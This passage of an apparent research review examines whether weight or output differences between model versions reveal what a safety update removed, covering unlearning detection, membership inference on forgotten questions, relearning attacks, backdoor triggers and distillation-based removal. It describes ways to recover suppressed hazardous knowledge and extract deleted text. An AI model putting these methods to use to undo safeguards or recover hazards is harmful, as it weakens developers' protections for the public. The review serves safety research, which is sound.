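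Like Diff Mining, the adapter could uncover parts of a large set of changes. The Llama model with 52 hidden beliefs about reward models was asked 100 general questions, and its answers disclosed 16 of the associated behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. The answers did not state the aim that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

In both projects the researchers had chosen the behaviours, so they could write down the right answers. A more recent paper, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), defines the same task for an arbitrary weight difference τ, where the adapter should make the new version faithfully describe whatever change τ represents. For real updates, someone would first have to establish the correct description.

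### Exact prompts, similar documents or only the topic

Recovering the exact prompts behind a large model's safety update is not realistic on present evidence. The clearest reconstructions come from unlearning one small image in one step, and they get worse quickly with more images or steps. None of these experiments reconstructed a prompt from a language model's weight difference, and DIT could not recover even three digits. An emergency fix that uses a handful of prompts and very few steps would be the most exposed, but this is untested.

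Recognising a prompt is easier than reconstructing it. Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into their public collection in varying amounts. As the real data's share rose from about 10% to 90%, SELECT's choices became more useful and more similar to that data. If a developer used a published list of harmful requests, someone with the same list might be able to tell, but they would already have the prompts.

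When an update removes knowledge, the old version is a better source of exact text than ΔW. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) compares how much of their training text Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 7B reproduce before and after exact unlearning, which means retraining without the text to be removed. On one measure of successful extraction, Llama-2 7B's score fell from 0.384 to 0.013 on a collection called MUSE, and from 0.050 to 0.006 on hazardous text from WMDP. The old version can therefore reproduce some of the deleted text directly, but it reproduced very little of the hazardous text.

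Similar documents are a more plausible result, but they may resemble the training data only in their effect on the model. SELECT found texts that trained a model almost as well as the real data but were barely closer to it in meaning than random texts were. For a refusal update, such texts might be any requests that teach a model to refuse, whether or not they concern the hazard that prompted the update.

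DIT identified the topic for most of its hidden-topic models. TRACE left open whether anyone could tell a refusal update about poisons from one about malware, but DIT distinguished 100 new topics among models that had all learned the same kind of behaviour, so an adapter trained on refusal updates with known subjects might make that distinction too. Nobody in these studies trained one. It would have to work on fully fine-tuned models, where DIT lost much of its accuracy on Qwen, and on models trained with refusals that never name the refused subject.

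## Updates that remove or block knowledge

Nearly all the experiments so far tested methods on models that had learned something new, such as a habit of mentioning whales or a set of false facts about cakes. A safety update mostly adds refusals or noise, and the hazard is in the knowledge it removes or blocks.

Suppose someone gives both versions of a model the beginning of an answer about poisons. The table shows invented logits for three possible next words.

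| Next word | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| "the" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "toxin" | 5 | 1 | −4 |

If these were the only possible words, the probability of "toxin" would fall from 87% to 0.6%, and that of "sorry" would rise from 2% to 95%. A list of the largest rises would start with "sorry", which reveals only that the new version refuses, while "toxin" would top the list of largest falls and point to the hazard.

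Diff Mining counts only increases, so it would miss a suppressed word such as "toxin". Its list might be even less useful after unlearning with RMU, which makes the logits for hazardous questions close to random, so arbitrary words would fill the top places. The readouts from the weights are less one-sided. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded every direction with both signs, so a suppressed word could in principle appear in their lists.

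Ranking the falls in logits instead of the rises is easy, but finding text on which the hazard word had a high logit before the update is harder. Neither version is likely to write "toxin" after "The train leaves at", and methods like RMU are designed to leave ordinary text unaffected. The largest falls should therefore occur on text about the hazard, which someone who doesn't know the subject may not think to try.

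Refusals can also hide other differences. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the first words of a backdoored model's answers to different kinds of prompts. The largest difference was between harmless prompts, which often got "Sure", and harmful prompts without the trigger, which usually got "Sorry". With the trigger, the answers to harmful prompts looked much like those to harmless ones, so the comparison did not reliably expose the backdoor.

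Comparing the weights of two model versions can show that an update removed something without showing what subject it concerned. Even when the comparison does reveal the subject, it can leave open whether the new weights still contain the knowledge.

### Whether the model has unlearned anything

Unlearning leaves traces in a model's answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish the answers of ordinary models from those of models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

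The team used RMU and NPO, a method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. The classifier received either the text of an answer or the last activations before the logits, and the activations gave the clearer signal. According to the team's conference poster, a classifier trained on one model's activations also worked well on other models. Someone could therefore train the classifier on models they had put through unlearning themselves, then apply it to a company's release.

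A comparison limited to a model's final layer could miss the traces of some updates. In Yi-34B, NPO visibly shifted the final layer's activations along their main direction, but the shift from RMU was clearer in an MLP matrix in layer 13.

Someone with two versions of a model could use the classifier to find out whether the developer's changes included unlearning, which is useful if the release notes don't mention it. The classifier doesn't identify the unlearned subject when the prompts are unrelated to that subject, but Chen and colleagues also found that statistics of a model's outputs can indicate whether a given text was among the material to forget.

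### Which subject the update removed

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published models: the "Who's Harry Potter" model, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, and a model with circuit breakers. WeightWatch flags conversations that align with ΔW's main directions either more strongly or more weakly than any of the ordinary chats in a reference set. The researchers removed every chat about the unlearned subject from that set, leaving about 30,000, and then asked the models questions about the subject.

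| Model | Flagged at the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats | False alarms on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The low rate for RMU may have to do with how little of the network it changes. RMU alters three layers, so WeightWatch has at most 120 meaningful directions to monitor, compared with more than a thousand when an update changes every layer.

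Even a 36% detection rate would be enough to confirm a guess about the removed subject, because WeightWatch would flag about 36 of 100 questions on that subject but only about one of 100 ordinary questions. Someone with a list of possible hazards could ask the new version questions about each and see which hazard's questions were flagged most often.

The researchers also ran an open-ended test, in which they gave WeightWatch no questions about the unlearned subject. They ran 50,000 ordinary chats through each model and looked at the chats that aligned most or least with each direction. This time they left chats about the unlearned subjects in the reference text, because WeightWatch can only pick out chats that the text contains.

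Many of the extreme chats concerned the removed subject. In one, a user asked for a story about Hermione Granger, and the "Who's Harry Potter" model set it at the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". The RMU model replied to a news article about West Nile virus with unrelated words and Greek letters. When a user asked in Ukrainian about staying safe online, the model with circuit breakers began its answer sensibly, then produced fragments of several languages.

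A keyword search of the extreme chats found "Harry Potter" in only 1.8% of those for the "Who's Harry Potter" model, compared with about 0.1% or less for the other two unlearned models and three ordinary chat models. The difference is clear, but a person reading the "Who's Harry Potter" model's extreme chats at random would need to read more than 50 on average to find one with the name.

The word "virus" appeared in 0.6% of the extreme chats for the RMU model, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary chat models, but "cooking" appeared in 1.5%, compared with 0.4% to 0.8%. Someone who didn't know what the developer had removed might conclude that it was recipes. Zhong and Raghunathan warn against reading too much into comparisons between these models, because they used far more chats for the ordinary models.

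The nonsense answers may be a better clue than the keywords. If a model writes fluently about most things but produces gibberish about West Nile virus, people can infer a good deal about what its developer tried to remove. They could find such topics without comparing weights, by running the new version on many ordinary chats and looking for incoherent answers.

Zhong and Raghunathan could also restore some of the suppressed knowledge and behaviour, with success that varied widely between unlearning methods.

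### Reading the subject from the damage

Unlearning also affects neighbouring subjects. A model that loses knowledge of dangerous viruses may get worse at ordinary biology, and this damage is another clue to what the developer removed. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, used a crosscoder to predict the damage without access to the unlearning data. Their method, MNEME, examines features that weakened, which earlier crosscoder research had largely left unexplored, as well as those that strengthened.

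Researchers applied RMU to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, lowering their WMDP scores to about 30%. For each model, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14, using 200 million tokens of general text from the Pile, a public collection. They measured how strongly each version used each feature, had a language model describe the features, and condensed each description into a subject of one or two words.

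The team compared the subjects MNEME predicted would suffer with the MMLU subjects on which the models had actually become worse. MNEME's predictions were 96% accurate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 47% for random choice. GPT-4o's predictions were also much less accurate than MNEME's, even though GPT-4o, unlike MNEME, knew what kind of knowledge the developer was removing.

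These accuracies don't show how many of the damaged subjects MNEME missed. Kassem and colleagues also tested MNEME on a model trained to write insecure code. MNEME's accuracy was 92.2%, but it identified only 63% of the subjects on which the model had become worse. A high accuracy on the unlearned models could similarly hide some misses.

Kassem and colleagues also did not test whether someone could infer the removed subject from the damaged ones. If the model got worse at virology, medicine and genetics, a person would reasonably suspect that the update concerned biological weapons, but couldn't tell which pathogen or technique it covered. They also point out that general collections may represent specialised subjects poorly, and that descriptions written by language models can be wrong.

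The same experiments suggest that crosscoders can show how much a model has unlearned as well as what it has unlearned. The crosscoder's decoder vectors generally became shorter as the models unlearned more, which the team interprets as the gradual suppression or removal of the old version's features.

### Picking out a single forgotten question

An update may also target something much narrower than a subject, such as a single question. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could identify the exact question a model had unlearned in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They produced 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2 7B, most of which had unlearned one question and its answer. The questions were about invented authors or real public figures.

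In the main test, the team tried each method on 101 of these models. For each model, the method received five questions without their answers, and the model had unlearned exactly one of them. The table shows how often each method ranked that question first, as reported in *FUMA*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Method | What it requires | Right question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 20.0% |
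| GPT-4 reads the new version's answers | New version's answers | 22.5% |
| Loss on each question | New version's probabilities | 19.8% |
| Change in loss between versions | Both versions' probabilities | 49.3% |
| Size of the gradient | New weights | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the LoRA adapter relative to the other weights | New weights and the adapter's location | 99.0% |

The answers revealed almost nothing, because the models replaced the forgotten facts with plausible inventions. The loss in the new version alone was no more informative, since some questions are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Suppose the loss on an obscure question rises from 4.0 in the old version to 4.1 in the new one, while the loss on the forgotten question rises from 2.0 to 3.0. The obscure question still has the higher loss, but the loss on the forgotten one has risen ten times as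 much. Having the old version for comparison therefore more than doubled the success rate.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights was even more informative. Deepak and colleagues think that unlearning raises the loss steeply around the forgotten question and hardly at all around its neighbours. The forgotten question would then have a large gradient, particularly in the adapter that did the unlearning. The best method divides the size of the gradient in the adapter by its size in the rest of the network, which corrects for questions that have large gradients everywhere.

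This method still ranked the right question first among 1,000 candidates in 98% of cases. The team also tried it on 30 models without a shortlist. They first ranked the public figures, kept the three most likely, then ranked the questions about those three. This found the right question among 2,878 possibilities for 90% of the models.

The target was also easier to identify when the model had unlearned more. The right answer stood out much more clearly from the runner-up when the model had unlearned 20 questions about one person rather than just one question. Longer training had the same effect. Trying harder to make a model forget something may therefore make the forgotten material easier to recognise.

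But the conditions were favourable. The team trained each model for 600 passes over a single question, so the unlearning had one sharply defined target. They also knew which weights belonged to the adapter. A developer can hide those weights by merging the adapter before release, though subtracting the old weights would still show which matrices changed. The right question was always among the candidates, even in the test without a shortlist. The experiment makes it more plausible that someone could recognise the exact material behind a narrow safety update, but it doesn't show that they could identify a question they hadn't already thought of.

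### Whether the knowledge is still there

"Unlearning" has several meanings. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, distinguish making a model behave as if it had never seen some data, teaching it to refuse, suppressing certain output, and replacing one fact with another. Only the first aims to match a model trained without the data. A model that refuses every time may have lost no knowledge, and a developer who says a model has "unlearned" a hazard may mean only that it refuses.

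Other recent research supports Reisizadeh and colleagues' evidence that hazardous knowledge usually survives unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that a model's test scores can collapse while its internal representations stay intact, in which case the forgetting is reversible. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations in five languages before and after unlearning. The activations barely changed in the first two thirds of the layers, though slightly more for Chinese. They changed sharply only in the later layers, so unlearning had mainly altered how the model turns its knowledge into words.

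This pattern also affects which layers to compare between two versions. Researchers usually apply crosscoders and the Activation Difference Lens to the middle layer, where these models had hardly changed. RMU is different because it acts directly on the activations of a layer the developer chooses.

A common way to test whether knowledge has survived unlearning is to train the model a little further on related material and see how quickly its scores recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran this test on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone WMDP unlearning. It also measured how much unlearning had changed each model's internal structure, separately for the target subject and for general content.

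The versions that had changed a lot on the target subject and little elsewhere regained substantial knowledge. RMU's accuracy recovered by 27 percentage points and that of a variant, Adaptive-RMU, by 30. Some versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their performance on every subject. Across all 11 versions, those that had changed more on the target subject tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). The sample is small, but it suggests that a large, well-aimed change is not a sign that a model has forgotten the most.

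In these tests, a change confined to one subject usually meant that the update had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. Subtracting one version from the other can't reveal knowledge that remains in both. Such changes should otherwise be the easiest to interpret, since little else is mixed in with them.

Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge survived an update. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some tests add substantial new information to the model. If a model answers questions about a virus after further training on texts about viruses, it may have learned the answers from those texts. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge and gets the same extra training. If the unlearned model learns to answer much faster than the comparison model, some of the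 knowledge must have survived.

### Removal that leaves less behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model, judging by its answers, seemed to have forgotten Korean.

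But when the team then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights still held something that its outputs did not show. The team also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model. It behaved the same way but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

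This suggests a practical way to remove a capability: suppress it with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The fresh network learns the first model's behavior but very little of its suppressed knowledge. Distillation worked better when the unlearning had already worked well. On arithmetic, it helped less after RMU than after a method that had preserved more of the wanted skills and suppressed more of the unwanted ones.

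Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damage follows the rule

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the old weights are gone). On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

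Damaging the weights would also make ΔW much harder to read. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the old version and unlearning changed it to 0.49. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.3, the damaged weight is 0.4·0.49 + 0.6·0.1·0.3 = 0.214. This is 0.286 below the old value, and unlearning accounts for only 0.004 of the drop. Distillation then changes the weight again. Because the rule shrinks every weight in proportion, the strongest directions of ΔW would probably be mostly those of the old matrix, whatever subject the developer had removed.

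Such thorough removal may always take a lot of compute. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that researchers tend to assume they can separate a capability from the rest of a network with much less compute than retraining takes. In practice, the same weights support many behaviours, and what people see as one capability isn't a separate module. If so, developers who need a quick safety fix will probably keep blocking knowledge more often than removing it.

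Among unlearning methods that take less compute, one can leave considerably more knowledge in the weights than another, even when both perform similarly on tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models with almost identical accuracy on the material they were meant to forget and similar performance on ordinary text. Models regained less of that material after further training when the unlearning method included a technique that accounts for the minor components of a model's activations.

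The most thorough option is to keep the hazardous text out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on biological threats, but it weakened the protection from circuit breakers. The filtered models were the most resistant to every attack but one. Some attacks that act on a model's activations were unexpectedly effective in multiple-choice tests. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

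After full distillation or filtering, the weight difference is no longer useful, but comparing the two versions' answers can still reveal the missing subject, because the new version will do badly on it while the old one does well. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* also describes a way to extract the deleted training text itself by comparing both versions' logits, even when the developer has retrained the new version without that data.

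## From experimental models to real releases

Most of the experimental models in these studies changed in only one way. A company's new release usually changes safety, style, languages and reasoning together, so ΔW contains the sum of those changes.

Suppose training on new languages and reasoning changes a matrix in ten directions that are stronger than the strongest direction from safety training and don't overlap with it. The safety direction then ranks eleventh. WeightWatch would include it because it keeps the 20 strongest directions of each matrix, but the lens readouts that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested would not, because they keep only four. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the traces in activations, which gives reason to doubt that results from narrow fine-tuning carry over to releases.

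### WeightWatch on three released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan ran WeightWatch on three open-weight chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with its base model. ΔW therefore covers everything the developer did to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is a bigger change than most safety updates make, but a realistic mixture of changes.

The researchers passed the same million conversations through all three models, 800,000 from WildChat and 200,000 from UltraChat. For each direction, they listed the 30 conversations that aligned with it most and the 30 that aligned least, and took ten from each list. GPT-5.1 then described what each set of ten had in common, in at most ten words. One of the Llama labels is "Refusals to jailbreak prompts; final word consistently 'request'." The researchers searched the labels for keywords, and the table gives the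 share of directions with a label containing each keyword.

| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "jailbreak" | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| "sexual", "sex" or "porn" | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| "weapon", "bomb" or "gun" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "drug" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "hack" or "malware" | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
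| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "politics" or "political" | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

Refusal training is visible even in a change this broad. Someone with both versions of Llama and no documentation could tell that Meta had trained the model to refuse some requests, including requests for sexual content. But none of the models' labels mention weapons or drugs, and only one mentions hacking or malware, though the developers presumably trained their models to refuse dangerous requests on those subjects too.

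The reference chats may explain this. If WildChat's users asked for sexual stories far more often than they asked about bombs, the ten chats furthest along a refusal direction would mostly be about sex. The label would then reflect those users' requests more than the developer's concerns.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether the labels predicted behaviour. Qwen and Llama had more labels about step-by-step answers than OLMo did. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers and 70% of Llama's, but only 30% of OLMo's. On 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers believe nobody had documented Qwen's heavy emoji use before. Qwen also repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, which fits its political labels.

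These tests compared the chat models with one another, not with their base models, so they don't establish that fine-tuning caused the differences. The emoji labels correctly predicted only Qwen's behaviour. OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama, although it had one emoji direction and Llama had two. None of the confirmed findings concerns a hazard.

### The check against OLMo's training data

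OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare the labels with it. They sampled 3,000 examples from the supervised fine-tuning and DPO data and had a language model sort them by topic.

| Topic | Share of supervised examples | Share of DPO examples | Directions with a matching label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
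| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |

The amount of data on a topic poorly predicted the number of directions it produced. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples and produced none, while refusals made up about 1% or less and produced 16. This is encouraging for anyone trying to read a safety update, because it suggests that a small share of safety examples can produce a detectable change. The base model could probably already write about politics and marketing, whereas refusing was new to it and required a larger change.

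Zhong and Raghunathan similarly suggest that WeightWatch missed some topics because a topic can be present in the training data without changing the model's behaviour much. For example, OLMo was trained on many mathematical examples but solves only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. If they are right, WeightWatch missed the political examples because training on them had little effect on the model.

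However, the labelling can also omit a subject that appears in the chats. For one Llama direction, two of the ten sampled chats, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political ideology. The other eight were about unrelated subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar. GPT-5.1 mentioned the politics when it could write at length, but its short label was "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments."

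The chats also differ less between models than the labels do. The researchers searched the most extreme chat at each end of every direction for the Chinese word for "socialism". They found it in 11 chats for OLMo, 15 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, but only Qwen had labels that mentioned politics.

A missing label could therefore mean that the training had little effect, that the subject never came up in the reference chats, or that it came up but the summary left it out. In the last case, someone can still find the subject by reading the chats more carefully. But a person with only two versions of a model and a list of labels can't tell which explanation is right, so the lack of a label about poisons is very weak evidence that an update had nothing to do with poisons.

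### Comparing the answers instead

Someone who wants to know what changed can also ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, and on AuditBench it worked about as well as truncating the weight difference.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding differences between two model versions from their answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often in one version's answers.

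The team then tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts, measuring how often each description applied and, when it applied, how often it pointed to the right version. The two methods scored about the same, but the simpler one gave more general descriptions. For two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method's description was that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature-based method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change nobody had documented before.

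Ordinary prompts can also reveal fairly uncommon behaviour. The team compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right version every time. A hazard that comes up much less often would go unnoticed. If one chat in 100,000 concerns nerve agents, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

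Comparing two versions' answers can show that something is wrong without identifying the subject. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two versions differ on groups of related prompts. They kept a description only if a second language model could use it to tell which version had written new answers. For the "Who's Harry Potter" model, none of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed this test, but about 10 of 50 passed on a set of prompts that mostly ask the model to complete text about particular people and things.

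According to those descriptions, the unlearned model more often left blanks, made factual errors and gave vague answers. None of the themes summarising the descriptions mentions Harry Potter. WeightWatch did turn up Harry Potter for the same model, but only because its reference text contained chats about the subject.

The answers were more revealing when the team used a method that edits individual facts in the weights. After ten such edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's answers kept returning to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about entertainers. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. Evidently, a very narrow change can affect unrelated answers in ways that reveal what was edited.

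Broader training makes it difficult to work out why a model's answers changed. Pope and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned from DeepSeek R1's worked solutions. Of 135 descriptions, 108 passed. Several concerned safety, because the new version rejected harmful suggestions and deception more consistently. But the training was meant to teach reasoning. The team suspects that the model picked up the safer behaviour along with the reasoning, since DeepSeek had trained R1 on human feedback. Someone who did not know how the new version was trained might conclude that the developer had fixed a hazard.

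### Agents that choose their own questions

A fixed set of prompts misses any difference between two models that those prompts don't reveal, so researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts to find differences. An agent works for up to ten rounds, and in each round it can request up to five answers per prompt from both models. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings.

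For two of the three pairs of Gemini models, the differences the agent found included a change in refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to give instructions for violence or making weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a short stock phrase. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sometimes complied, and when it refused, it explained why and suggested safe alternatives. The agent found these changes without being told to look for them, even though the releases differed in many other ways. It rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model.

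The change in Flash-Lite also shows that a newer version does not always refuse more. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer stock refusals than their predecessors. A weight difference that strongly affects refusals could therefore come from training the model to refuse less.

To test the agents, the team gave one of two otherwise identical models a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as answering in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one successful run, the agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts of up to about 175 characters. In another test, the model used British spelling only when the prompt contained spelling mistakes, and none of the starting prompts contained any. In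 one example from that test, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

The agents also failed to notice that a version of Gemma 2 9B assumes its user is a woman. They reported other differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers and less formatting. Kempf and colleagues' methods failed on the same model, and the researchers found that few of their prompts gave it any occasion to reveal the assumption. The DeepMind team blames the experimental model, because its training also changed things that were easier to notice. This problem would be worse in a real release.

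### What the weights might still add

Subtracting the weights adds little if asking both versions a few hundred questions already reveals a change. It could be more useful when nobody thinks to ask the right question.

Suppose an update blocks a jailbreak that depends on an odd phrase. An agent that compares answers is unlikely to find the jailbreak, because no ordinary prompt contains that phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues found several triggers by searching the weights, without using any triggered prompts, though only after narrow fine-tuning.

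Goel and colleagues' adapters could identify a hidden topic but not the trigger code that activated it. For a release that changes many things at once, the weight differences may be more useful for choosing what to ask the model than for finding a trigger directly.

### Successive releases from one developer

Nobody appears to have published a test in which someone recovered a known safety fix from the weights of two ordinary releases by the same developer. Such a test requires both sets of weights and a reliable account of what the developer fixed, but developers rarely provide enough detail. The weights of some releases also can't be subtracted from each other, because new models often have new architectures, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out.

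*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used for its Phi-3 family of small open-weight models. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, tested a candidate version. The developers then built training data for the problems the team had found, fine-tuned the model and sent back a new candidate. After several rounds, the share of harmful answers to the red team's prompts had fallen by an average of 75%.

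Each round is the closest AI equivalent of a software patch, since somebody found particular flaws and trained the model to remove them. The company named the broad categories that the red team tested, including phishing and cybersecurity, hate speech, sexual content and violence, but did not list which weaknesses each round fixed. It also mixed the safety data with its other preference data in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so even if someone had the candidates from before and after a round, ΔW would combine the safety changes with the others.

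The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a later model, is even less specific. It states that the red team spent two weeks on the model and found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft then addressed with more safety training. That description is too vague to check whether a readout from the weights was right.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its May 2025 revision, R1-0528. Outsiders have studied the revision by questioning it. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) draws on a test that put 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several Chinese models, in English, Chinese and Finnish, and classified each response as complete, evasive or a refusal. It uses this data and questions of its own to identify changes from earlier DeepSeek models.

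*DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, by thezvi, passes on an observation that R1-0528 also fixed various shortcomings named in the original R1 paper. These were not necessarily safety problems, but the example shows how a developer's own list of known faults can make a difficult analysis of the weights unnecessary.

The most suitable pair comes from Alibaba, which made a version of Qwen3-4B whose only additional training was for safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how. The developers took harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, from the public WildJailbreak collection and had the model answer each one eight times. They dropped the prompts on which all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, which left 13,700 for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode in which it doesn't. They then used reinforcement learning with this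 reward:

- min(−10, h) if the answer or the reasoning is unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- h otherwise

where h is a score for helpfulness from another model. If h is 3, for example, an unsafe answer earns −10, a refusal −5 and a safe answer 3. The model therefore learns to respond safely without simply refusing.

On test prompts that were nearly all harmful, the model's share of safe answers in non-reasoning mode rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and its refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. When the developers rewarded safety alone, the model refused 96.6% of the time. Its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests changed by only a few points in either case.

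This update, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, would be a hard test for many of the methods. A readout that looks for words such as "sorry" could mislead people, because the new version refuses less than the old one. Researchers could use the public account of the update to check whether a method correctly identified the kind of prompts involved. But the prompts cover many sorts of harm, so the pair can't show whether anyone could identify one particular hazard.

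### The missing experiment

To test whether a weight difference reveals a specific fix, researchers would have to make the updates themselves and hide what each one fixed from the people or AI agents trying to identify it.

Researchers could start with OLMo, because its public fine-tuning data would provide a realistic mixture of style, languages and reasoning. For each of 20 subjects, they would train five new versions of the model on the general data plus refusals on that subject. Some of the subjects could be harmless stand-ins, such as beekeeping. Others should be subjects that the model already partly refuses, because a new refusal probably leaves a clearer trace than a stricter version of an old one. Versions trained on the general data alone would show how often a method detects a fix that doesn't exist.

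Refusals on the chosen subject should make up a varying share of the examples, perhaps from 10% down to 0.1%. Refusals on all subjects make up about 1% of OLMo's own data. Half of the versions should learn refusals that name the subject and half a stock phrase that doesn't, since the adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained failed to report details that had appeared only in users' messages.

Three groups of AI agents would then try to identify each subject. The first could question only the new version, the second could question both versions, and the third could also use the weights, with tools such as WeightWatch and the token lists that Kocher and colleagues gave their agents. All three groups would have the same limits on questions and computing. Each agent would first name the subject in its own words and then choose from the list of 20, where a random guess would be right 5% of the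 time.

The most important result is how much better the agents with weights do than those that can only question both versions. If the question-only agents identify the subjects of 60 of the 100 updates, the standard error is √(0.6·0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. If the two groups' results are independent, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Researchers could narrow this margin by training more versions, which is affordable for a model with 7 billion parameters.

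A developer could extend the test to a real release by writing down exactly what it had fixed, leaving the sealed description with a third party when it published the weights, and opening it after outside teams had submitted their guesses. Before opening it, the developer would have to judge whether revealing the fix could endanger people who still use the old version.

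## Who gains from reading a difference, and what developers can do

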